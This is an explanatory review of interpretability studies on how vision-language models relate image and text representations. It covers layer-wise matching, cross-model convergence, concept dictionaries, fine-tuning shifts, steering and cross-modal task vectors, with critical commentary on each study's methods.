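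Recognition fell to nearly zero for most categories at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered. In the last layers tested, GPT-5 oddly recognised fewer of the animals with the hint (15 to 25%) than without it (35 to 40%), so these rates must be quite noisy. The drop remained when the researchers weighted all patches equally. It did not occur in InternVL 3 8B, another vision-language model, which they tested only on animals.

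They also compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photos of each fruit. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word was closer to photos of its own fruit. Between roughly layers 15 and 22, both words were closer to white noise than to either fruit. But when the researchers used each photo's best-matching patch instead of the average of its patches, the right fruit scored higher even in those layers, so the middle layers still contain a match that averaging the patches obscures.

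The search may fail even when the model has a match, so a failure to synthesise a recognisable image is not evidence that the model lacks one. Wybitul and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. Their successes are stronger evidence, because the word's vector was the only information about giraffes that the search received.

### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in more than their conclusions.

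| | Venhoff and colleagues | Wybitul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B, frozen | Gemma 3 4B, trained on images and text |
| Images | Ordinary pictures | Synthesised for each word |
| Vectors | Complete | Centred by subtracting an average |
| Question | Do visual tokens look like text at this layer? | Does a word's direction have a recognisable visual meaning? |
| Earliest clear match | Around layer 18 of 26 | Layer 1 of 34 |

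The difference in centring could explain much of the disagreement, but this is an inference that neither study tests. Suppose every visual token has a common component of length 10 that never occurs in text. A patch of giraffe also has a component of length 1, at right angles to the common one, in the direction that represents "giraffe" in text. An SAE that reconstructs the giraffe component perfectly but none of the common one misses 100/101 of the squared length, or about 99%. If the common component is subtracted first, the SAE misses nothing. Image synthesis could therefore succeed at layer 1 while the reconstruction error stayed high until later layers had changed the common component.

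Other results fit this explanation. In GLM-5.2 with an added projector, the average image and text vectors were nearly at right angles at the input, yet the visual tokens already distinguished objects from background. For separately trained models, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that centring and normalising the vectors consistently improves the match.

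A common component explains the late match of descriptions less well, because it would activate the same atoms on nearly every image, and Venhoff and colleagues discarded such atoms. The Mid-Layer Leap offers another explanation. If early visual tokens most resemble text from the middle layers, an SAE trained on early-layer text may lack the atoms to describe them. The models' training may also matter. Gemma 3's language model was trained on images and could have developed an early match, whereas Gemma 2 was frozen and could not adapt to the visual tokens.

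Running both methods on both models would help separate these explanations. For the frozen Gemma 2, researchers could replace the average visual token with the average text vector, rescale the tokens to the length of text vectors, and apply the SAEs again. If the errors in the early layers were then similar to those for text, and the descriptions fit the images, the common component would be the main cause of the early mismatch. Applying the layer-18 SAE to visual tokens from layer 1 would test the Mid-Layer Leap. If image synthesis worked at layer 1 of the frozen Gemma 2, an early match would not require training on images.

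A match at layer 1 also doesn't show when the model uses it. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Process then Retrieve*, using PaliGemma, which has 18 layers. They found that visual tokens are already organised by meaning at the input, with similar image regions close together, and argue that the model uses them mainly in its last layers. When they replaced the visual vectors in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4, the output hardly changed. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical, averaged 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same replacement at the text positions.

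That comparison overstates the contrast. The text positions include the last one, from which the model produces its answer, so inserting an early vector there would ruin almost any output. The small effect of the visual replacement may also mean that the model had already extracted the relevant information from the image. Inserting the early visual vectors into the middle layers had a larger effect, with a divergence of 0.89, which fits this reading.

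### The semantic hub

Replacing one modality's vectors with the other's tests more directly whether the model uses a shared representation. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models bring inputs with similar meanings close together in their intermediate layers, whether the inputs are sentences in different languages, code, sounds or images. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from the separate senses.

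Their criterion is relative. An image must be closer to its own caption than to an unrelated one:

$$\cos\big(h_l(\text{image}),h_l(\text{caption})\big)>\cos\big(h_l(\text{image}),h_l(\text{other caption})\big)$$

where *h<sub>l</sub>* is the model's vector at layer *l*. As with caption rankings in CLIP, a component that all images or all captions share usually has little effect on this comparison.

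Wu and colleagues first tested the idea on English and Chinese sentences. Translations had closer representations than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The team then ran 1,000 MS COCO images and their captions through LLaVA and Chameleon, which was trained on images and text together instead of having an image encoder added later. In both models, matching images and captions had closer representations than mismatched ones, although neither model's training loss directly compares images with captions.

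They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In some intermediate layers, the logit lens ranked the correct colour word first in the whole vocabulary for more than 20% of the patches. On ordinary photos, LLaVA's patches matched the labels of the objects in them much better than they matched random labels. In Chameleon, patches matched the correct labels better than random ones at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

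The intervention used Chameleon and images with two colours. Suppose an image is half red and half green, and the aim is to make the model see blue in place of red:

1. Take the vectors that the output layer uses for the words "blue" and "red", and subtract the second from the first.
2. At the positions of the red patches, replace the model's vectors with this difference, from a chosen layer onwards.
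3. Leave the green patches alone.
4. Ask which two colours are in the image. Only "blue and green" counts as a success.

At the best layer, this worked in more than 80% of 48 cases. The green half is a control. If the inserted vector made the model say "blue" whatever it was asked about, the model would probably get the other colour wrong.

The result shows that Chameleon can use a vector made from words in place of an image patch. It does not show that the model's own vector for a red patch resembles the word "red", and the weak results for Chameleon's object labels give some reason to doubt that it does. The model might also copy the inserted colour word into its answer without treating it as part of the image. Wu and colleagues tried questions that need more reasoning, such as which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon could not answer these even without an intervention.

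An experiment with sounds partly answers the objection about copying. Wu and colleagues played animal sounds to SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. They added the difference between two animals' word vectors, for example to turn a mammal into a bird. The answers shifted in the expected direction, although the researchers hadn't used the vectors for "yes" or "no".

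### Vision and language models trained separately

All these models learned from images and text together, or at least had a projector trained on both. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that models trained on only one modality also come to match, because networks' representations converge on a common model of reality as the networks grow and learn from more data.

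Since two separate models have different coordinates, researchers can't take the cosine between a vector from one and a vector from the other. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each of 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score for pair *i* is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share:

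$$s_i=\frac{\big|\mathcal N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k},\qquad k=10$$

If three of the ten nearest photos are paired with captions among the ten nearest, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found higher scores for stronger language models, which they took as evidence of convergence.

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, examined where in the two networks the match occurs. They compared DINOv2, trained only on images, with the language models BLOOM and OpenLLaMA on 1,000 MS COCO images and their captions. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map with a penalty on large weights, then measured how well it predicted one model's vectors from the other's on held-out examples.

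Predictions were poor in the early layers and best in the middle-to-late layers of both models. However, early language layers still predicted the late vision layers fairly well, while early vision layers predicted no language layer well. He and colleagues suggest that language models move beyond the surface form of their input sooner than vision models do.

Turning the photos grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not notably lower the scores. Removing the background did lower them, and removing the objects lowered them further. The match therefore depends more on what the photos show than on their overall appearance.

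When He and colleagues scrambled the word order of the captions, scores fell for predicting text vectors from images but stayed about the same for predicting images from captions. They take the drop as evidence that the shared code depends on word order. A simpler explanation is that scrambling changes the text vectors in ways that can't be predicted from any image. Since scrambling barely affected the prediction of images, most of what the captions contributed to it may come from their words regardless of order, as in a bag-of-words model.

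Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image improved the match, and adding more captions helped up to about ten. Captions differ in content and wording, and averaging reduces these differences. Averaging did not help when the researchers paired the captions with the wrong images.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also finds the best match in late layers. It compares every layer of DINOv3 with every layer of Qwen3-8B by neighbour overlap. On the Wikipedia pairs, overlap peaks at 0.143 between layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. The final layers never gave the best score. About 100 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the overlap, although the language models' vectors have 1,536 to 5,120. If text in the later layers of a language model best matches a finished image representation, this would help explain why visual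 tokens inserted at the first layer look unlike text tokens there.

However, searching for the best pair of layers can exaggerate the match. Deeper models have more pairs to search, and the highest of 1,000 scores will usually exceed the highest of 100 even when the models are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling which captions belong to which images and repeating the whole search. A score counts as evidence of a match only if it is higher than the scores shuffled data usually produce.

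The correction changed the result for global measures, which compare how two models arrange all the examples at once. With one such measure, linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's performance and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while with neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are near one another but not on the distances between them.

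### The match in larger collections

The strongest criticism is that 1,024 examples are too few. In such a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing more similar is available. In a larger one, a vision model might match a photo of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding up to 15 million image-text pairs for the models to choose neighbours from.

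For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. Pairs of models of the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding examples does not by itself bring the overlap close to zero. The image-text overlap stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all examples. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

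This also affects Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so the local match that remains after their correction is fairly coarse. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million examples is still thousands of times what would be expected by chance, so the models clearly have something in common. But if they had converged on the same representation, their close neighbours would match as well as their distant ones.

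The evidence that stronger language models match vision better also weakened. The trend disappeared with a million examples and ten neighbours. On the original 1,024 pairs, recent language models did not continue the earlier trend when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and overlap with DINOv3 was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on the long, detailed descriptions in the DOCCI dataset. When a language model shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so the content of the captions probably matters more than their length.

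The same study found neighbour overlaps above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models on MS COCO and DOCCI, higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. This does not mean the separate models are better at finding captions, because CLIP's training compares images with texts and does not directly require their neighbours to agree. The study's main results use ten neighbours among 1,024 examples, so they do not address the objection about larger collections.

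Koepke and colleagues tested whether better captions would close the gap, using ImageNet photos and generated descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions improved the match, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Their evidence that the remaining disagreement lies within categories is mixed. When they compared how models rank the distances between images of the same class, the match between vision and language models was 77 to 85% as strong as the match between two vision models. For distances between class averages, the figure was similar, at about 84%.

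The decline in larger collections is better evidence for their view. Even with the 500-word descriptions, the overlap among a fixed number of neighbours fell as the collection grew from 1 to 49 images per class.

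## Concepts grounded in both pictures and words, and how fine-tuning changes them

When a model writes "dog" in a caption, the vector it computes depends on the picture as well as the word. Pictures of a black dog, a puppy and a hot dog can all lead to the same word through different vectors. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) used these differences to learn a small dictionary of concepts for one word at a time, then described each concept in both images and words. Later work compares such concepts before and after fine-tuning to see what changed.

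### Twenty concepts for the word "dog"

Most of the experiments use DePALM, a captioning model that joins a frozen CLIP image encoder to OPT-6.7B, a frozen language model with 32 layers. A trained module between them compresses each image into ten visual tokens. For "dog", the steps are:

1. Run MS COCO photos through the model and keep those for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog". This leaves 3,693 photos.
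2. For each photo, record the language model's vector at layer 31, at the position where it first predicts "dog". The vectors become the columns of a matrix *Z*, which has 4,096 rows.
3. Factor *Z* into a matrix *U* of 20 concepts and a matrix *V* of their activations on each photo.
4. Find the five photos that activate each concept most.
5. Apply the model's output layer to each concept, as the logit lens does. Take the 15 most likely tokens and keep the meaningful English words among them.

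The factorisation solves

$$\min_{U,V}\ \|Z-UV\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k,m}V_{km}\qquad\text{with } V\ge 0,\ \|u_k\|\le 1$$

As in SpLiCE, the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second penalizes the activations, here with λ = 1. The length of each concept *u<sub>k</sub>* is limited because the solver could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the concepts longer and the activations smaller. Activations cannot be negative, but the concepts can contain negative numbers, as the model's own vectors do. This method is called Semi-NMF.

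Parekh and colleagues chose 20 concepts because this was generally the smallest number that removed at least half of the reconstruction error. The concepts can therefore leave almost half of the vectors' squared length unexplained.

One of the concepts for "dog" corresponds to hot dogs. Others correspond to black fur, brown fur, long hair, puppies, dogs running or playing, groups of animals, and dogs with cats. To describe a new photo, the method keeps *U* fixed and solves only for the activations. One test photo most strongly activated the concepts for long hair, small dogs, and black and white colouring.

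### How well the pictures and the words agree

To test the dictionary on new photos, Parekh and colleagues took each photo's most active concept and measured how well that concept's words matched the photo. Their main measure, CLIPScore, is 2.5 times the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text, with negative values set to zero. They also measured overlap, the average share of a concept's words that appear in another concept's list.

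| Source of the words | CLIPScore, "dog" | CLIPScore, 30 other nouns | Overlap, "dog" | Overlap, 30 other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.52 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Concepts learned from noise images | 0.43 | 0.52 | – | – |
| The 20 longest vectors in *Z* | 0.55 | 0.63 | 37% | 44% |
| PCA (orthogonal directions) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.4% | 5% |
| K-means (averages of clusters) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 50% | 45% |
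| Semi-NMF | 0.61 | 0.63 | 9% | 16% |
| Human captions | 0.78 | 0.76 | – | – |

Random words score 0.52, so the useful range is narrow. Semi-NMF's words score about a third of the way from random words to human captions for "dog", and about halfway for the other nouns. K-means matches the photos about as well, but many of its concepts have the same words, so Semi-NMF's main advantage is variety. In LLaVA, the score for "dog" was 0.60, compared with 0.54 for random words.

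Because CLIP supplies both the score and DePALM's image encoder, the encoder might have inflated the results. Parekh and colleagues tried two other encoders in its place, one trained on ImageNet labels and one trained to fill in missing parts of images. The scores for "dog" were 0.61 and 0.60, so the agreement doesn't depend on CLIP's encoder.

However, the choice of position and layer makes some agreement likely. At layer 31, just before the model writes "dog", the output layer's top words are largely alternatives for the next word of the caption. For a photo of a brown dog, these include "brown", since the caption could continue "a brown dog".

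An experiment on the visual tokens partly addresses this concern. Parekh and colleagues collected 1,752 vectors from visual tokens that the output layer decodes as "dog" and factored them into concepts. Six of the 12 concepts they show resembled concepts from the text positions. Visual tokens come before the caption and cannot attend to it, so the model distinguishes at least some kinds of dog before it starts generating the caption.

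In early layers, the words for each concept matched its images no better than random words did. The match improved at around layers 20 to 25, and Parekh and colleagues conclude that the concepts start to become multimodal there. But the photos for each concept already formed sensible groups in earlier layers, even though the words didn't fit them. Decoding early-layer vectors with the output layer generally works poorly, so the improvement may be due more to the decoding method than to the model.

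A concept's top five photos can also make it look more consistent than it is. Parekh and colleagues labelled about 160 test photos by hand and checked those that activated a concept to more than half its maximum. All the photos for the hot-dog concept showed hot dogs, and 93% of those for "black dog" fitted the label. The figure was 76% for "brown or orange dog", which sometimes responded to dark dogs, although nothing in its top photos and words suggested this. For "bulldog" it was 50%, because the concept also responded to toy dogs.

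### Sorting concepts into visual, textual and multimodal

CoX-LMM, Parekh and colleagues' method, needs a new dictionary for each word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cover everything a layer represents, but its atoms need labels. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) labelled 5,000 of the 131,072 atoms in an existing SAE for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They used images with questions and answers from the LLaVA-NeXT dataset.

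For each atom, they select the five samples with the highest average activation over image patches and the five with the highest average over text tokens. They then use a larger model, LLaVA-72B, to identify a common concept in each set. For the visual label, they give it the images with inactive patches blacked out, along with the questions and answers. For the textual label, they give it the text with the active tokens marked, along with the images.

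An atom with both labels counts as multimodal if the labels have a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN (another dual encoder). Otherwise, it counts as textual or visual, depending on which label fits its data better. One multimodal atom responded to pictures of breakfast food and to words such as "eggs" and "bacon". This method gave 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal concepts.

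The number of multimodal concepts depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Of the 249 atoms with both labels, 223 pass at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9. High similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since CLIP gives even a word and its negation similar embeddings. The labelling model was also given both modalities each time, which could make its two labels more alike.

The reported improvement of up to 45% is in percentage points and applies to the visual labels. To test a label, CLIP or ALIGN ranks all the labels by how well they match the images that label came from, with the inactive patches blurred. The label counts as correct if it ranks among the first *n*. Averaged over *n* from 1 to 5, the success rate with ALIGN was 67%, up from 22% for an earlier method that showed the labelling model only the masked images. With CLIP, it rose from 25% to 66%.

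Part of this gain may come from producing fewer labels. The earlier method found 1,391 visual concepts, so each label had more competitors, and more of the labels probably described unclear atoms. The number of correct labels by the strictest ALIGN test rose from about 180 to at least 220, a much smaller improvement than the increase in the rates.

The ranking also uses the same images as the labelling, so it does not test whether a label predicts what else activates the atom. The question and answer might add details that identify those images but have nothing to do with the atom. When Lanza and colleagues used the earlier method's own measure, which compares images with broad categories such as "object" or "texture", the average CLIP score rose only from 20.8 to 22.0 and the ALIGN score stayed at 16.7. They tested the textual labels more strictly, by having a language model use each label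 to judge other sentences. These labels scored 0.78, similar to labels from SAEs of text-only models.

### Concepts before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of data. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, fine-tuned LLaVA on three subsets of Visual Genome descriptions, with about 27,000 mentioning places, 21,000 mentioning colours and 5,000 mentioning sentiments. They then ran the same images through the original and fine-tuned models and extracted 20 concepts from each, again for one word at a time. They did this with K-means, so each concept is the average of a cluster of vectors.

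*Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) measured change by matching each original concept with the closest fine-tuned one and counting the top words they shared. Some concepts kept most of their words, while others changed completely. After fine-tuning on places, concepts for "bus" gained words such as "district" and "crossing", which were not among the keywords used to choose the training data. In a smaller captioning model, covered in the paper's supplement, the concepts for hot dogs moved less than those for dogs.

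A *shift vector* describes how a concept moves. If *a<sub>m</sub>* and *b<sub>m</sub>* are the vectors for image *m* before and after fine-tuning, and *A<sub>k</sub>* is the set of images in concept *k*'s cluster, the shift is

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m)$$

Khayatan and colleagues added each shift to its original concept. In most cases, the result shared more top words with the matching fine-tuned concept than the original did. They conclude that simple addition can partly recover the fine-tuned concepts from the original model.

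With K-means, some recovery follows from the arithmetic. The original concept *u<sub>k</sub>* is the average of the *a<sub>m</sub>* in its cluster, so these cancel:

$$u_k+\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}b_m$$

The shifted concept is the average fine-tuned vector for the same images, which helps explain why adding the shift at exactly its original length worked best, or nearly so, in all three cases. A good match means that fine-tuning kept roughly the same images together. It does not show that the original model could have predicted the new concepts, because the fine-tuned model supplied every *b<sub>m</sub>*.

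Recovery was better when the vectors for a concept's images all moved in similar directions. The correlation between this consistency and recovery was 0.65 for colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for sentiments. A single shift vector therefore summarises the change well for only some concepts.

### Steering answers with the same arithmetic

None of this shows that the model uses the concepts. A concept's top images and top words may fit together convincingly even if its vector has no effect on the output. *Steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, can test whether the vector has an effect.

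To turn "yes" answers into "no", Khayatan and colleagues averaged the vectors for samples answered "no", subtracted the average for samples answered "yes", and added the difference at LLaVA's last layer. The table gives the results for about 4,900 questions.

| Intended change | Original answer | Target answer | Accuracy on that type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" to "no" | −828 | +828 | 90.8% → 69.0% |
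| "1" to "3" | −215 | +144 | 58.5% → 54.5% |
| "white" to "black" | −98 | +441 | 71.1% → 58.4% |

Accuracy on the other types of question fell by at most about two points. But the vectors don't always replace one specific answer with another. The number of "black" answers rose by 441 while the number of "white" answers fell by only 98, so most of the new "black" answers must have replaced something other than "white".

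Steering at the last layer is also weak evidence about concepts. Apart from a rescaling step, the output layer only multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *W*, so adding *s* gives

$$W(h+s)=Wh+Ws$$

The added term *Ws* is the same for every question. If it raises the score of "no", the model will output "no" more often, whatever the picture shows. Such a vector can change the answer without affecting what the model has computed about the image.

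Khayatan and colleagues also steered Qwen2-VL at layer 23, where later layers still process the result. The "no" vector was much less specific there. The number of yes-or-no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034, and accuracy on questions outside the yes-or-no and number categories fell from 74.7% to 40.8%.

The caption results are more informative because the vectors enter LLaVA at layer 20 of 32. A vector for colour raised the number of captions that mention colours from 1,309 to 2,561, and one for places raised mentions of places from 430 to 796. In Qwen2-VL, adding a vector at layer 19 reduced the harmful requests the model answered from 45 to 5 out of 100. The model still answered 97 of 100 questions about preventing the same harms, so the vector did not make it refuse everything.

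However, each of these vectors is the difference between the averages of two groups of samples, and computing it requires no concept dictionary. The results show that a middle layer contains directions that affect the output, but they don't show that any labelled concept is one of those directions.

Khayatan and colleagues did use the dictionary in an experiment on gendered words. They grouped the vectors for gendered words such as "woman" into five concepts, did the same for neutral words such as "person", and steered each gendered concept towards its closest neutral one. In LLaVA, this made 632 of 794 gendered captions neutral, compared with 232 for a single vector between the two overall averages. Steering by concept also did better in Idefics2 (315 of 815, against 237) and Qwen2-VL (300 of 926, against 134).

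This is the study's best evidence that the separate concepts affect the output. But the vector used in the concept-based method also depended on the kind of word the model was generating, which may explain some of the method's advantage.

### Removing a concept instead of adding it

Adding a vector can force an effect that the model would not normally produce. Lanza and colleagues, for example, changed the stories LLaVA-NeXT wrote by setting single atoms to nearly 20 times the average activation. They tried only three atoms, one of each kind, and say their findings do not establish a causal relationship. Removing a concept at its normal strength better tests whether the model needs it.

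Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, ran such a test on atoms that multimodal training had changed. They took SAEs for three text-only language models and trained these SAEs further on vectors from the text positions of the corresponding vision-language models. They then selected atoms that were active with images and whose directions had turned more than most. Among these, they looked for atoms that were especially active on spatial questions and stayed active when a neutral prompt replaced the question. Replacing the question excludes atoms that respond only to words such as "left".

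To remove an atom with direction *v*, which has length 1, they subtract the part of each text-position vector *y* that lies along it:

$$y\leftarrow y-(y\cdot v)\,v$$

They do this at every layer so that later layers cannot restore it. In LLaVA-MORE, a newer version of LLaVA, removing an atom for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on the related spatial questions and by 0.1 on general questions. Removing the top spatial atoms in the three models lowered spatial accuracy by 10.1, 12.3 and 14.6 points on average, and general accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 points.

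A typical atom probably has a smaller effect, because the averages cover the atoms with the largest drops, and Batra and colleagues tested each atom on the questions that activated it most.

It is also unclear what the control was. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the same group, reports on six of the same atoms, and five of its six control values match those in the later paper. But the earlier paper describes the control as removing random atoms from the same layer, while the later one describes it as removing the same atom and testing on non-spatial questions. The results on general questions are still good evidence that the damage is specific.

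Removing some spatial atoms damages the ability their labels describe, so those labels are more than plausible stories. The concepts for "dog" and most of the labelled atoms in LLaVA-NeXT may still be only that, because the researchers didn't remove them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that concepts with the same label can have different directions or causal roles, so evidence about one "above" atom does not carry over to another.

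A direct test of the brown-dog concept would be to remove it in a middle layer and check whether the captions still mention dogs but no longer call them brown. If nothing changed, the concept might still matter elsewhere in the model. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts in language models seemed impossible to steer until the researchers extracted the vectors from different tokens or layers.

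## How instructions and examples become one task representation

A user can ask a model for a country's capital in words, or show it a few countries with their capitals and let it infer the task. The examples can identify each country by name or by a picture of its flag. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether these prompts lead to the same *task vector*, an internal vector at one token position that encodes the task the model should perform.

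Each of the six tasks has three forms. The table shows two of them. The third is an image example, which replaces the name with a picture but keeps the answer as text.

| Task | Text example | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Greece : Athens | The capital city of the country: |
| Currency | Italy : Euro | The last word of the official currency of the country: |
| Latin name | Gray Wolf : Canis lupus | The scientific name of the animal's species in latin: |
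| Young animal | Common Dolphin : calf | The term for the baby of the animal: |
| Colour | Persimmon : orange | The color of the food: |
| Flavour | Strawberry : sweet | The flavor descriptor of the food: |

### Moving a task from text to a picture

*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another to see what it causes. For capitals, one test goes as follows:

1. Give the model five text examples, each with a country after "Q:" and its capital after "A:".
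2. At a chosen layer, record the vector at the last colon, the position from which the model predicts an answer. This is the task vector.
3. In a new run, give the model a picture of a flag in the same format, with no examples and no instruction.
4. At the same layer, replace the vector at the last colon with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Check whether the first token of the output matches the first token of the right capital.

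Without the patch, the second run contains nothing about the task, and accuracy was at most 0.01 on average. The recorded vector comes from a run without any image, so it contains no information about which flag is shown. To answer correctly, the later layers have to combine the task from the patched vector with the country from the visual tokens.

Luo and colleagues used 100 test items per task and chose the layer for each model using separate items. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Idefics2 (an adapter-based model built to handle several images in a prompt) and Mantis-Fuyu, which has no separate vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from image examples, so it has no scores for them.

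| Source of the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Vector from text examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 0.14. The same text examples work much better as a single patched vector than as part of the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, the models often described the picture or repeated the input instead of doing the task. Luo and colleagues point out that the examples still produce a task vector even then, but the model fails to apply it to the picture that follows.

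Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For young animals and flavours, patching LLaVA-1.5 scored the same as always giving the most common answer, and worse than prompting. In Idefics2, the best model, the patched text vector beats image examples on average only because of young animals, where it scored 0.62 against 0.12. On the other five tasks, the patched vector averages 0.48 and image examples average 0.49. Text-to-image transfer is real, but the evidence from Idefics2 that text examples convey a task better than image examples comes from one task. In Mantis-Fuyu, the advantage is spread over more tasks.

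The prompting baseline is also unusually weak, which may be because the text examples are so short. In three further tasks, such as naming the colour of a man's shirt, the text examples were detailed descriptions of pictures, and prompting scored 0.63 and patching 0.69. A model apparently has much less trouble applying a pattern to a picture when the examples describe pictures than when they are single words. The template does not explain the weak baseline, since Idefics2 scored 0.15 with prompting and 0.54 with patching when Luo and colleagues used its own chat format. Training matters too, since *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) found that models learn better from examples after training on documents that mix several images with text. LLaVA-1.5 was not trained on such documents.

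Transfer also works from images to text. In Idefics2, vectors from image examples scored 0.42 on text queries and 0.31 on image queries, so some of the errors on images must come from failing to recognise what is shown. The same problem affects vectors from text examples, whose accuracy on capitals falls from 0.97 when the query is a country's name to 0.61 when it is a flag.

### Vectors from a model that has never seen an image

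LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 were built from text-only language models, Vicuna and Mistral respectively. Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to each vision-language model and to the language model it was built from, then compared the task vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, against 0.58 for vectors from mismatched tasks. That baseline is probably high because every vector is taken at the same token, a colon.

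A high cosine is not very surprising, because the vision-language model began with the original's weights, so patching is a stronger test. On pictures, LLaVA-1.5 reached an accuracy of 0.37 with Vicuna's task vectors and 0.32 with its own. Idefics2 reached 0.52 with Mistral's and 0.51 with its own. A vision-language model can therefore apply a task vector to a picture even when the vector comes from a network that had no training on images. This fits the earlier result for GLM-5.2, whose frozen text-only weights could use image vectors from a trained projector.

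It also leaves open whether the "cross-modal" task vector is neutral between images and text, or is a text representation that the model has learned to produce from images as well.

### Vectors from instructions

An instruction such as "The capital city of the country:" also ends in a colon, so it yields a task vector without any examples. In Idefics2, these vectors were about as accurate on image queries as vectors from five text examples. For this comparison, Luo and colleagues ignored capitalization, because an instruction does not specify whether to write "Orange" or "orange". That choice seems to matter, because correctly spelled instructions scored 0.39 in a separate test of typing errors, compared with 0.51 for text examples in the main results. Typing errors lowered accuracy only slightly, to 0.35 after two swaps of neighbouring letters.

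Averaging the two vectors worked better than either one:

$$v=\tfrac12\,(v_{\text{instruction}}+v_{\text{examples}})$$

With five examples, the average of the instruction and example vectors scored 18 points higher than the example vector alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives a general definition of the task, less biased by the choice of examples, while the examples show the format of the answer.

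Averaging the two vectors would change nothing if they were identical, so the gain shows that instructions and examples lead to slightly different representations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for text-only models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attention heads that carry a task from instructions only partly overlap with those that carry it from examples. The vectors are close enough for later layers to use any of them, but calling them one representation overstates their similarity.

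Luo and colleagues also patched instruction vectors into prompts that already asked for a different task, such as another question about the same picture. This switched the model to the new task more often than writing that task into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The difference was smallest for formatting requests, which are often compatible with one another. GPT-4o judged only which task the model attempted, not whether its answers were correct.

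### Input, task and answer

To follow the task vector through the network, Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last colon at each of Idefics2's 32 layers. For capitals, the result changed in three phases:

- **Input.** In roughly the first half of the layers, the likeliest token was the one that stands for the colon itself.
- **Task.** In the next 40%, it was a word that sums up the task, such as "headquarters".
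- **Answer.** In the last 10%, or about three layers, it was a city, such as "Rome".

Text and image examples went through the same phases at similar depths. At layer 18, in the task phase, the top words for both were often similar, though those from image examples were less clear.

| Task | Top words from text examples | Top words from image examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | headquarters, cities, city | headquarters, administr, cities |
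| Latin name | species, genus, habitat | species, genus, mamm |
| Flavour | flavor, taste, mild | yes, none, anger |

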